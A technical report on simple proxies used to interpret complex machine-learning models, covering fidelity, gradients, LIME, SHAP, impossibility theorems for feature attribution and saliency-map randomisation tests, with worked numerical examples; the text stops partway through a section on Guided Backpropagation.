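# Simple proxies for complex models: how they are built, when they help, and when they mislead

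## What a proxy for a complex model is

A proxy for a complex model is a simpler object that people study in the model's place. In machine learning, the complex model, or target model, is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour is determined by millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training process rather than by rules a programmer wrote. The model's owner can print out all of these numbers and still not know why it turned down a loan application. Researchers therefore build a proxy they can read, such as a short weighted sum or a small decision tree, and draw conclusions about the target model from it. How far those conclusions hold depends on how the researchers made the proxy and what they want to conclude.

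Researchers use the terms "proxy" and "surrogate" loosely. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses both for any helper model from which someone derives an explanation. It is useful to reserve "surrogate" for a proxy fitted only to the target model's inputs and outputs. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that engineers use "surrogate" to mean a fast emulator of a slow simulation, and that the emulator may be just as hard to understand as the simulation.

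The methods used to build proxies vary widely in age. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traces least squares, still the standard way to fit a straight line, back to Legendre. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the internal states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one input at a time. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rebuild a larger network's internal numbers from a few active parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers much of this history, still lists "the proxy fidelity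 problem" among the field's open problems.

### Functions, layers and activations

A model can be treated as a function *f*: it takes an input *x* and returns an output *f*(*x*). Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that neural networks are functions in this strict sense, with the same input always giving the same output. (A chatbot's answers vary because the software around the network picks words at random from the probabilities that the network computes.)

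A function is linear, in the loose sense that allows a constant term, when each input adds a fixed amount per unit whatever the other inputs are. The logic function XOR is not linear. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Raising the first input from 0 to 1 raises the output if the second is 0 and lowers it if the second is 1, so no fixed weight for the first input can be right.

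Neural networks get such functions by working in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers that reach it and passes every sum through a simple bend, very often the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The numbers that come out are the network's activations. Two of them are enough for XOR:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad f(x) = h_1 - 2h_2$$

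The input (1, 0) gives activations 1 and 0, so the output is 1. The input (1, 1) gives activations 2 and 1, so the output is 0. Without the ReLUs, the two layers collapse into a single weighted sum, which cannot compute XOR. The activation $h_2$ is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so it is naturally read as representing "both". Researchers call such a property of the input a feature, and in large networks they usually look for features in directions that span many activations. A large language model also uses other operations, but much of its computation is this same arithmetic with thousands of activations in each layer.

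### The general recipe

Most proxies come out of one recipe, which Ribeiro and colleagues wrote down for LIME and which works far more widely. In a slightly more general notation:

$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, D) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *G* is a family of simple candidates, *D* a set of inputs, *L* a measure of the mismatch between candidate and target on those inputs, and Ω a penalty that grows with the candidate's complexity. The proxy *g*\* is the candidate with the smallest total. The person who builds the proxy chooses all four, and each choice partly determines the result before the target model has any influence.

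The family of models from which a proxy is chosen determines what the proxy can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A proxy whose only inputs are which patches of the photograph are present cannot express that rule, because the sepia tone is not confined to any one patch.

The inputs in *D* determine where the proxy is supposed to match the target model. On the three inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the sum $x_1 + x_2$ reproduces XOR exactly. When the fourth input, (1, 1), is added, the best straight-line fit under squared error becomes the constant ½, which ignores both $x_1$ and $x_2$. When *D* consists of inputs around one chosen input, it is called a neighbourhood. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that however well a proxy fits in one neighbourhood, there is another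 in which its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the target model and the whole simple family. A wide set of inputs can cause other problems. Yao and colleagues describe how a proxy fitted to a mixed population can settle on an average case that matches none of the groups in it, or show a rising trend where the trend within every group falls (Simpson's paradox).

The mismatch measure defines what counts as an error. Squared error compares the outputs of the proxy and the target model. Han and colleagues show that comparing their slopes instead determines a linear proxy's weights but not its intercept. Neither measure is uniquely correct. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that rival measures disagree mainly because each fills in a shared but incomplete requirement differently.

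The penalty increases with the proxy's complexity, which may be measured by the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Finding the best linear model exactly under a penalty on the number of weights can take a lot of computation. As Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, *p* possible inputs give 2<sup>*p*</sup> subsets to choose from, or over a million for only 20 inputs. Without some such limit, though, even a model from a "simple" family can be hard to interpret, as when a linear model has hundreds of sizeable terms.

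This report deals mainly with four kinds of proxy, which differ chiefly in the family *G*. A straight-line proxy approximates the target model near a single input with a weighted sum. Principal components keep only the few directions along which a network's activations vary most. Clustering replaces a large collection of inputs or activations with a few groups, each with a typical member. Sparse proxies use only a few parts at a time from a large set, either to rebuild activations, as sparse autoencoders do, or to replace a layer's computation, as transcoders do. The last three kinds often match the activations at some point inside the model rather than the whole model's output, and *L* then measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals.

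### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a proxy's outputs match the target model's on a stated set of inputs. If the outputs are decisions, one can simply count agreements; Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe fidelity in this way, as an accuracy score with the target model's decisions as the answer key. For numerical outputs the usual measure is R-squared, the share of the variance in the target's outputs that the proxy accounts for:

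$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the target's average output on those inputs. A perfect copy has an R-squared of 1. A proxy that always returns the average has 0, and one that does worse than the average has a negative value.

Suppose the target model is *f*(*x*) = *x*² and someone fits a straight line to it on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. Least squares gives *g*(*x*) = 3*x* − 1.

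| *x* | Target *x*² | Proxy 3*x* − 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 4 and the target's squared deviations from its average of 3.5 add up to 49, so R-squared is 1 − 4/49, or about 0.92. That is high, but on the inputs 4, 5, 6 and 7 the line's R-squared is about −1.2. It would also be wrong to conclude from the line that every extra unit of *x* adds 3 at *x* = 0, where the target is flat.

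Testing a single input is even less informative, since this line crosses the curve at two points and has no error at either. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) raises the same problem for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that researchers run in isolation. A circuit may compute a vastly different function from the full network and match its output only at the tested input.

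### Outputs, mechanism and world

People use proxies to support claims about what the target model will output for given inputs, what steps it takes to produce those outputs, and, most ambitiously, how the subject of its training data (disease, house prices, language) works in the world. Fidelity is direct evidence only for claims about outputs.

A proxy can match a model's outputs without computing them the same way, as two methods of sorting a list show. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until none are left. Selection sort swaps the smallest item into first place, then does the same with the remaining items. Given the list 3, 2, 1, bubble sort passes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 before reaching 1, 2, 3, while selection sort gets there in one swap. Both methods give the same output for every list, so each is a proxy of perfect fidelity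 for the other. But someone who used selection sort to predict what bubble sort holds in memory after the first swap would expect 1, 2, 3 instead of 2, 3, 1.

There is no agreed answer to how different two procedures must be to count as different mechanisms. *Intensional Constructed Numbers* (2017), a talk on how to define an algorithm, allows that a good formal definition might count even bubble sort and insertion sort, two textbook sorting methods, as the same algorithm. A claim about mechanism therefore needs a stated level of detail. For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set that level by saying that the intermediate values in an explanation should closely match the model's activations at each layer. They call this explanatory faithfulness and distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which is about matching outputs. A plainer name for explanatory faithfulness is mechanistic faithfulness.

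Researchers have nonetheless often inferred a model's mechanism from its outputs. In the research they surveyed, Jacovi and Goldberg found the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Sorting already refutes that as a general rule, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly it can fail inside a neural network. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then examined every subnetwork. Eighty-five subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in about 536 different ways on average. The networks were tiny, and the number of interpretations fell when the researchers trained one network on several logic functions at once, so the counts may not carry over to large models.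 The experiment still shows that perfect agreement on outputs can be compatible with tens of thousands of candidate mechanisms.

Researchers can also ask which parts of the input matter, a question that falls between comparing outputs and comparing mechanisms. They study it by intervention, which means deliberately changing something and observing what follows. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether one language model can stand in for another. They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far each model's answer shifted. For the median pair of models, one model's answers accounted for about 72 per cent of the variance in the other's answers, but its shifts accounted for only 45 per cent of the variance in the other's shifts. Some of the higher figure reflects the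 fact that capable models tend to be right about the same questions. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the gap reversed, and the shifts were more closely related than the answers. High agreement on outputs can therefore come from the questions as much as from any similarity between the models. Philosophers of science have separately debated whether a proxy with the wrong mechanism can still explain anything, including for other kinds of model.

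A proxy can describe its target model accurately and still mislead about the world, because the model may be wrong, or right for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy on unseen posts from the same collection. It relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. A proxy that gives "Posting" a large weight describes this classifier well but provides no information about atheists.

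Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured the gap using data on medical insurance charges. A neural network predicted the charges with an R-squared of 0.87, and a linear model fitted directly to the charges reached 0.78. A linear surrogate for the network had a fidelity of 0.92 but an R-squared of only 0.67 on the charges. Some drop is expected, since on the data used for fitting no linear model can beat the one that least squares fits to the charges. But a drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is oddly large. If the surrogate were the best linear fit to the network, about 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained would have to be a linear function of the inputs, and training should have removed that part first. An imperfectly fitted surrogate seems a likelier cause, so the 0.67 is not a good guide to how large the gap usually is.

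A second test by Eshbaugh, on California house prices, does not depend on that figure. He trained a network on the middle 80 per cent of the income range. A linear proxy matched the network about equally well in that range and in the top tenth, with a fidelity near 0.65 in both. The proxy predicted prices much worse than the network did in the middle range, but better in the top tenth, where the network was outside its training data. Fidelity did not reflect this change because it measures how closely the proxy matches the network, not how accurately the proxy predicts prices.

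A target model is weak evidence about the world on its own, even if it predicts well and someone has described its mechanism correctly. Many data sets allow several models that have nearly the same accuracy but rely on different inputs, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Vidal and Ferry treat this as an opportunity, since a builder can choose the most readable of the good models. But it is a problem for someone who wants to know which inputs matter in reality, because faithful proxies for two of those models can give different answers.

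## Straight-line approximations around a single input

Two proxies for the same model can both be accurate and still disagree, because they may cover different ranges of inputs. For example, an applicant whom a bank has refused a loan wants to know what counted in that one case. A straight-line proxy, which is a weighted sum of the input features, may match the model well for similar applications even if it is a very poor copy of the whole model. People usually get the weights from gradients, LIME or SHAP. Researchers call the list of numbers, one for each feature, an attribution. In this literature, a feature is one entry in the model's input, such as income or a word, rather than something the network represents internally.

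### The gradient as a slope

For a model with one feature, the gradient is the slope of the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at the chosen input and runs in the same direction there. With several features there is one slope for each, measured while the others stay fixed. Near a chosen input *a*, the tangent approximation is

$$f(x) \approx f(a) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(a)\,(x_j - a_j)$$

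Gradients take little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every feature at once. Training already relies on the same calculation. When the features are the pixels of an image, the slopes form a saliency map.

The tangent is exact at *a*, and its error grows faster with distance when the function bends more sharply. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, the error at distance *r* is at most β*r*²/2.

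Take *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.5 sin(10*x*), a line of slope 1 with a ripple on it. Its derivative is 1 + 5 cos(10*x*), so the gradient at *x* = 0 is 6. A least-squares line over the whole interval from −2 to 2 has a slope of about 0.99. Other intervals give other slopes:

| Interval used for the fit | Slope of the line |
|---|---|
| Tangent at 0 | 6 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 5.52 |
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 2.73 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.71 |
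| −1 to 1 | 1.12 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.99 |

Each of these slopes is correct for its own neighbourhood. Between −2 and 2, the line of slope 0.99 has an R-squared of 0.91, while the tangent's is about −23. Between −0.05 and 0.05, the tangent's R-squared is above 0.99, while that of the 0.99-slope line is only 0.31. The tangent's slope of 6 is therefore the one to use for a change in *x* of 0.01, and the slope of 0.99 is the one to use for a change of 2. The function's slope changes by up to 50 per unit of *x*, so the error bound guarantees that the tangent is within 0.1 of the function only for inputs within about 0.06 of zero.

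A gradient of zero is also easy to misread, because the feature may still affect the output when it changes by a larger amount or together with other features. Let *f* = min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1), which rises with the sum of two features until it reaches a ceiling of 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so a small change to either feature leaves the output at 1 and both gradients are zero. This is called saturation. Setting one feature to 0 still leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

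The product *x*₁*x*₂ has zero gradients at the origin for a different reason. The slope for each feature equals the value of the other, and both values are zero there. The features interact, so moving both at once raises the output if they move in the same direction and lowers it if they move in opposite directions. These effects cancel in a linear fit. The best straight-line fit over any square centred on the origin is therefore flat, so widening the neighbourhood doesn't help.

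A method called integrated gradients handles saturation better. It averages each feature's gradient along the straight path from a baseline input to the chosen one, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. For min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1), both gradients are 1 for the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 for the second half, so each feature gets ½.

### How LIME fits its line

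LIME replaces the tangent with a fitted line, which lets the user choose how wide the neighbourhood is. It first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of a photograph, and makes perturbed copies of the input by deleting some parts at random. It then runs the target model on each copy and gives the copy a weight π(*z*) that shrinks with its distance from the original. Finally, it fits a linear model by weighted least squares:

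$$\min_{w}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_j\Bigr)^2$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if part *j* is present and 0 if LIME has deleted it. LIME also limits the number of non-zero weights.

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores the two-word film review "not bad" at 0.9, where 1 is fully positive. The review has only four versions, so random sampling is unnecessary. Let the weight π halve with each deleted word. The table gives invented classifier scores and the predictions of LIME's and SHAP's lines for the same review.

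| Words kept | Classifier's score | Weight π in LIME | LIME's line | SHAP's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| not | 0.4 | ½ | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| bad | 0.1 | ½ | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| (none) | 0.5 | ¼ | 0.1 | 0.5 |

LIME's line starts at 0.1 and adds 0.5 for "not" and 0.2 for "bad". The positive weight on "bad" is reasonable for this review because deleting the word lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, even though "bad" on its own scores only 0.1. The weight describes only inputs close to this review, so it does not show that the classifier generally treats "bad" as praise.

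The weights also depend on how π falls with distance. For the same classifier, "not" gets 0.35 and "bad" gets 0.05 if all four versions count equally, but they get about 0.8 and 0.5 if the empty review counts for almost nothing. The limit on non-zero weights is another choice that affects the explanation of a long document. A word may be missing only because the user asked for ten words and it came eleventh.

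### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work among the players. In SHAP the players are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order and noting how much the expected output moves when each one arrives. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders. For a model with *d* features,

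$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep their values from *x* and the rest take values from background data. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *j*.

With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of ½. For "not bad", with deletion standing in for background data, the calculation is

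$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac12(0.4 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.35$$

$$\phi_{\text{bad}} = \tfrac12(0.1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.4) = 0.05$$

The two values add up to 0.4, the difference between the full review's score and the empty one's. SHAP's values always add up in this way. The values also define a straight line, and a common version of the method, Kernel SHAP, estimates them with a weighted fit much like LIME's. In the example, the line matches the scores of the full and empty reviews exactly but is off by 0.45 for both one-word versions.

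So an attribution that adds up correctly can still describe the model badly near the input. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as background, SHAP and integrated gradients both give each feature ½ for the capped sum min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1), and they give the same values for the product *x*₁*x*₂. The attributions therefore can't distinguish the two models, even though setting one feature to 0 takes the product from 1 to 0 and leaves the capped sum at 1.

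### Perturbed inputs that nobody will meet

Both LIME and SHAP rely on a model's outputs for inputs that may be unlike any real data. Removing words from a film review can leave only "not", and combining one house's floor area with another's number of rooms can produce nine rooms in 20 square metres. Training does little to ensure that a model's outputs are sensible in such cases, yet these inputs affect the line as much as realistic ones with the same weight. The line may therefore be a fair summary of behaviour that no user will encounter.

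As an extreme case, suppose that two features are always equal in real data, like a length recorded twice, and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The models *f* = *x*₁ and *g* = *x*₂ agree on every real input. But at (1, 1), SHAP gives the values (½, 0) for *f* and (0, ½) for *g*, because it mixes *x*₁ from one case with *x*₂ from another. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar set-up, with data confined to the line *x*₁ = *x*₂ and models that are constant on each cell of a grid. It shows that changing a model's outputs away from the data can change its SHAP values without changing any prediction on the data. A company could exploit this to hide its use of a feature.

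One response, conditional SHAP, is to fill in the missing features only with values that are plausible given the known ones. It gives (¼, ¼) for both *f* and *g*, so it no longer depends on impossible inputs. But it assigns credit to *x*₂ in a model that ignores *x*₂, and it is harder to estimate from data. It also doesn't determine which correlated feature matters more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that switching to conditional SHAP does not help when the features have equal causal effects. In its tests of that case, the order of the features flipped close to half the time under either version of SHAP. The software in those tests only approximates conditional SHAP, so the tests are weaker support than the proof.

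### When attributions are no better than guessing

SHAP cannot distinguish the capped sum from the product. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs of models exist for any attribution method that is complete and linear.

A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline:

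$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method credits each feature only for its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. Raw gradients and LIME are not complete. LIME's weights for "not bad", for example, add up to 0.7 instead of 0.4.

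Now suppose that someone wants to use an attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether a somewhat higher income would raise an applicant's score. They adopt a rule that turns attributions into answers. Sensitivity is the rule's chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is its chance of answering no when the truth is no, both taken for the worst-case model. A person who ignores the attribution and answers yes with probability *p* has a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

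$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in a chosen way inside the neighbourhood and bend as needed elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, since a ReLU network can join straight pieces in almost any pattern.

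An example with one feature shows the main idea. Suppose an applicant's income is 1 on some scale and the baseline income is 0. Model A is *f*(*x*) = *x*. Model B rises from 0 with a slope of 3 until *x* = 0.5, where its output is 1.5, and then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at *x* = 1. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant's income, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small rise in income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. A rule that predicts this effect from the attribution alone must treat the two models alike, so any gain in accuracy on A is matched by an equal loss on B. With many features, linearity makes it possible to build a separate function of this kind for each one and set every attribution to any desired value, without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

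This applies to some of the main uses of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues list describing local behaviour, detecting reliance on spurious features, and recourse (advising people what to change to get a different decision).

The theorem does not apply to raw gradients if the neighbourhood is small enough for the model to be nearly straight inside it. In the sine example, that would mean a few hundredths. At an income of 1 the gradient is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which answers the question. The theorem does not apply to linear models either, because their slope cannot change to compensate. The simplest solution is to run the model at incomes of 0.9 and 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. It is easy for one feature, but the number of combinations to try grows quickly when several features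 can change together.

This worst-case theorem guarantees that the model class contains misleading pairs, but it doesn't give the probability that training will produce one. Still, an auditor who knows only that a model is a neural network can't rule out such a pair, and nothing in the attribution shows that it is misleading.

### When an explanation is informative

Bilodeau and colleagues start from a particular question about the model. Günther and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation narrows down the possible models at all. Faithfulness alone does not ensure this, because an explanation that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful, yet the reader learns nothing from it.

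Their definition assumes that the reader already knows that the model belongs to some class *F* of functions and has seen its output at the input *a*. The remaining candidates are

$$F_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in F : g(a) = f(a)\}$$

After the reader sees the explanation, the candidates shrink to $F_{\text{explain}}$, the members of $F_{\text{predict}}$ that would have received the same explanation at *a*. The explanation is non-trivial if this rules out at least one function. To be informative, it must also leave a set that is less complex than before:

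$$R_n(F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(F_{\text{predict}})$$

The measure $R_n$ is Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. To compute it, draw *n* inputs at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the set that best matches the labels:

$$R_n(F) = \mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g \in F}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)$$

where the σ's are the coin-toss labels and the average is over both inputs and labels. A set with only one function scores 0, since one fixed function has no systematic success at matching coin tosses.

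An explanation can rule out a few functions and still be uninformative, as with the gradient of a decision tree. A decision tree splits the inputs into boxes and assigns one output to each box, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at a split. Learning that the gradient at *a* is zero rules out only the trees that split exactly at *a*. This makes the explanation non-trivial, but the remaining trees can fit noise just as well as before. For linear functions, the output and gradient at one input determine the whole function, so the gradient is as informative as possible.

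The main negative result for gradients is that the explanation does not reduce complexity at all for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Take the function in $F_{\text{predict}}$ that best matches a set of random labels. In a region around *a* too small to contain any of the sampled inputs, bend the function so that its gradient at *a* equals the one in the explanation. The function now belongs to $F_{\text{explain}}$ and fits the labels just as well, because its values at the sampled inputs have not changed. The same argument works for functions that stay within a fixed small distance of a straight line, as long as they may ripple arbitrarily fast. A reader who knew only that the sine example stays within 0.5 of some straight line would get no information, in this sense, from its gradient of 6.

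SHAP can also be uninformative, even though it takes account of the model's behaviour far from *a*. SHAP values at *a* depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with *a*. A decision tree of unlimited depth can match every random label with tiny boxes that avoid all those inputs, and still have enough freedom elsewhere to get the average right. SHAP is therefore uninformative for such trees. It is also uninformative for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though it recovers each feature's contribution exactly in that case. Knowing the exact contribution of an income of 40,000 does not constrain the contribution of 41,000 if the function can jump anywhere.

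Limiting the model's complexity can make the explanations informative. Gradients are informative if both the slopes and the rate at which they change are bounded, but bounding only the slopes is not enough. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, given a large enough sample. A developer can also add information to the explanation, such as a radius within which the gradient changes slowly, or a rule that guarantees the same decision for every case it covers (for example, an income above 50,000 and no missed payments).

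Günther and colleagues argue that a local explanation necessarily reflects and restricts what the model does elsewhere, because the methods probe the model at other inputs. This answers the objection that such an explanation is only meant to account for one decision. They conclude that local explanations are unsuitable for auditing unless developers vouch for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. They also doubt that these explanations would satisfy the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 86 deals with explanations of individual decisions.

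How widely that conclusion applies depends on what we can assume about real models. Trained networks are a narrower class than differentiable functions in general, and the paper cites accurate image classifiers whose gradients change slowly. But the definition requires only some reduction in complexity, however small. A bound of a million on how fast the slope can change would make gradients formally informative, yet the error formula for the tangent would guarantee very little beyond a tiny distance from the input. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a measure of how much information an explanation carries. Until there is one, the practical approach is to establish a bound for the model in question and calculate how far from the input the line can be trusted.

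### Explaining an expensive model with a cheap one

Fitting a line and checking it against the model both require queries to the model. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 perturbed copies of the input for each LIME or Kernel SHAP explanation of a language model's answer. By their estimate, explaining 50 answers from GPT-4o would cost more than $100. They therefore fitted the lines to the answers of small, cheap language models and used those lines to explain the expensive models. This cut the cost for GPT-4o by an average of 90.5 per cent, but each line then approximates the small model, which is itself a proxy for the expensive one.

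Before using a small model for a task, the researchers test on a sample whether its explanations are at least 90 per cent as faithful as the expensive model's own. Then, for each new input, they accept the small model's explanation only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise, they pay for the expensive model's explanation.

Liu and colleagues report "over 90% fidelity", but this is relative to the explanations that LIME or Kernel SHAP produces from the expensive model directly. The raw figures are the percentage of perturbed inputs for which the line predicts GPT-4o's answer correctly. For LIME, with the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as the cheap model, they are as follows (the last column is the ratio of the other two):

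| Data set | Line fitted to GPT-4o (%) | Line fitted to Qwen 7B (%) | Relative fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 91.7 | 89.6 | 98 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0 | 80.8 | 92 |
| Natural Questions | 97.7 | 89.4 | 92 |
| Large Movie Review | 78.4 | 70.9 | 90 |
| Fake News | 84.0 | 78.3 | 93 |
| Web Questions | 90.1 | 84.3 | 94 |

The raw scores for the cheap model are all below 90 per cent. On high-school chemistry questions, the line fitted to Qwen predicted GPT-4o's answers for only 58.6 per cent of perturbed inputs. This rose to 73.4 per cent where the two models agreed on the original question, compared with 80.4 per cent for the line fitted to GPT-4o itself. Liu and colleagues suggest that questions requiring precise calculation expose differences between models that general reading questions do not.

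Raw accuracy can also make an explanation look better than it is. If deleting words rarely changes GPT-4o's answer, a line that always predicts the original answer will score well while giving no information about which words matter. A better test is to act on the explanation and measure the result. The researchers used explanations to decide which worked examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts, removing as many as possible while keeping at least 90 per cent of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, random deletion removed 46 per cent of the examples, explanations from the cheap models removed 55 per cent and GPT-4o's own explanations removed 60 per cent. The paper describes the cheap models' explanations as reaching 91.3 per cent of the performance of GPT-4o's own, but their improvement over random deletion was about two thirds as large.

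The cheap explanations did better at finding examples that the researchers had planted to mislead GPT-4o. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, these examples had lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to below 80 per cent. Deleting examples at random left it at 79.6 per cent, while deleting those with negative weights in the cheap explanations raised it to 90.7 per cent, close to the 91.5 per cent reached using GPT-4o's own explanations.

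## Keeping only the most prominent parts

An attribution that gives each pixel of a 299 by 299 photograph a score contains 89,401 numbers. That is too many to read one by one, so people draw them as a saliency map and look at the bright parts. Researchers who study activations simplify in a similar way when they plot the two or three directions along which the activations vary most and ignore the rest. Both methods drop the small parts, which is safe only if size reflects importance for the question at hand, and a part can be large for reasons unrelated to how the model uses it.

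### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

Plain gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, and by 2018 researchers had several methods that gave cleaner pictures. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the signal goes back through a ReLU, which often gives a crisp outline of the object. GradCAM works on a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid of activations. It weights each channel by its average gradient and adds the channels up, which gives a blurry heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies the outline by the heat map.

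In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a crisp outline in a saliency map, which looks like evidence that the model has recognised the object, is evidence about the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, with random numbers. They started at the layer nearest the output and worked down until they had replaced every layer's weights, redrawing the maps at each stage and measuring how much the maps had changed. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and items of clothing. Separately, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained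 network.

Randomizing the weights changed the gradient and GradCAM maps a great deal but barely changed the Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps, even when every layer was random. For integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input, the signs of the attributions lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph in the maps. The bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the input, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image, especially when the background is zero, as it is for the digits.

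Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no model or training data, and the two looked strikingly similar. An untrained network can also produce edges. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of even colour and changes at an edge, so edges show up whatever the weights are.

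A map that stays the same after everything the model has learned is erased can't help anyone debug the model. If a map of a CT scan doesn't change when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. People are likely to miss this by eye because they expect a good explanation to look like an outline of the right object.

### Why some maps survive

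A network with one hidden layer is enough to see what Guided Backpropagation does. Let the output be a sum of terms $v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$, with all weights random. The two methods then give

$$\text{gradient} = \sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot x > 0} v_i\, w_i, \qquad \text{guided} = \sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot x > 0,\; v_i > 0} v_i\, w_i$$

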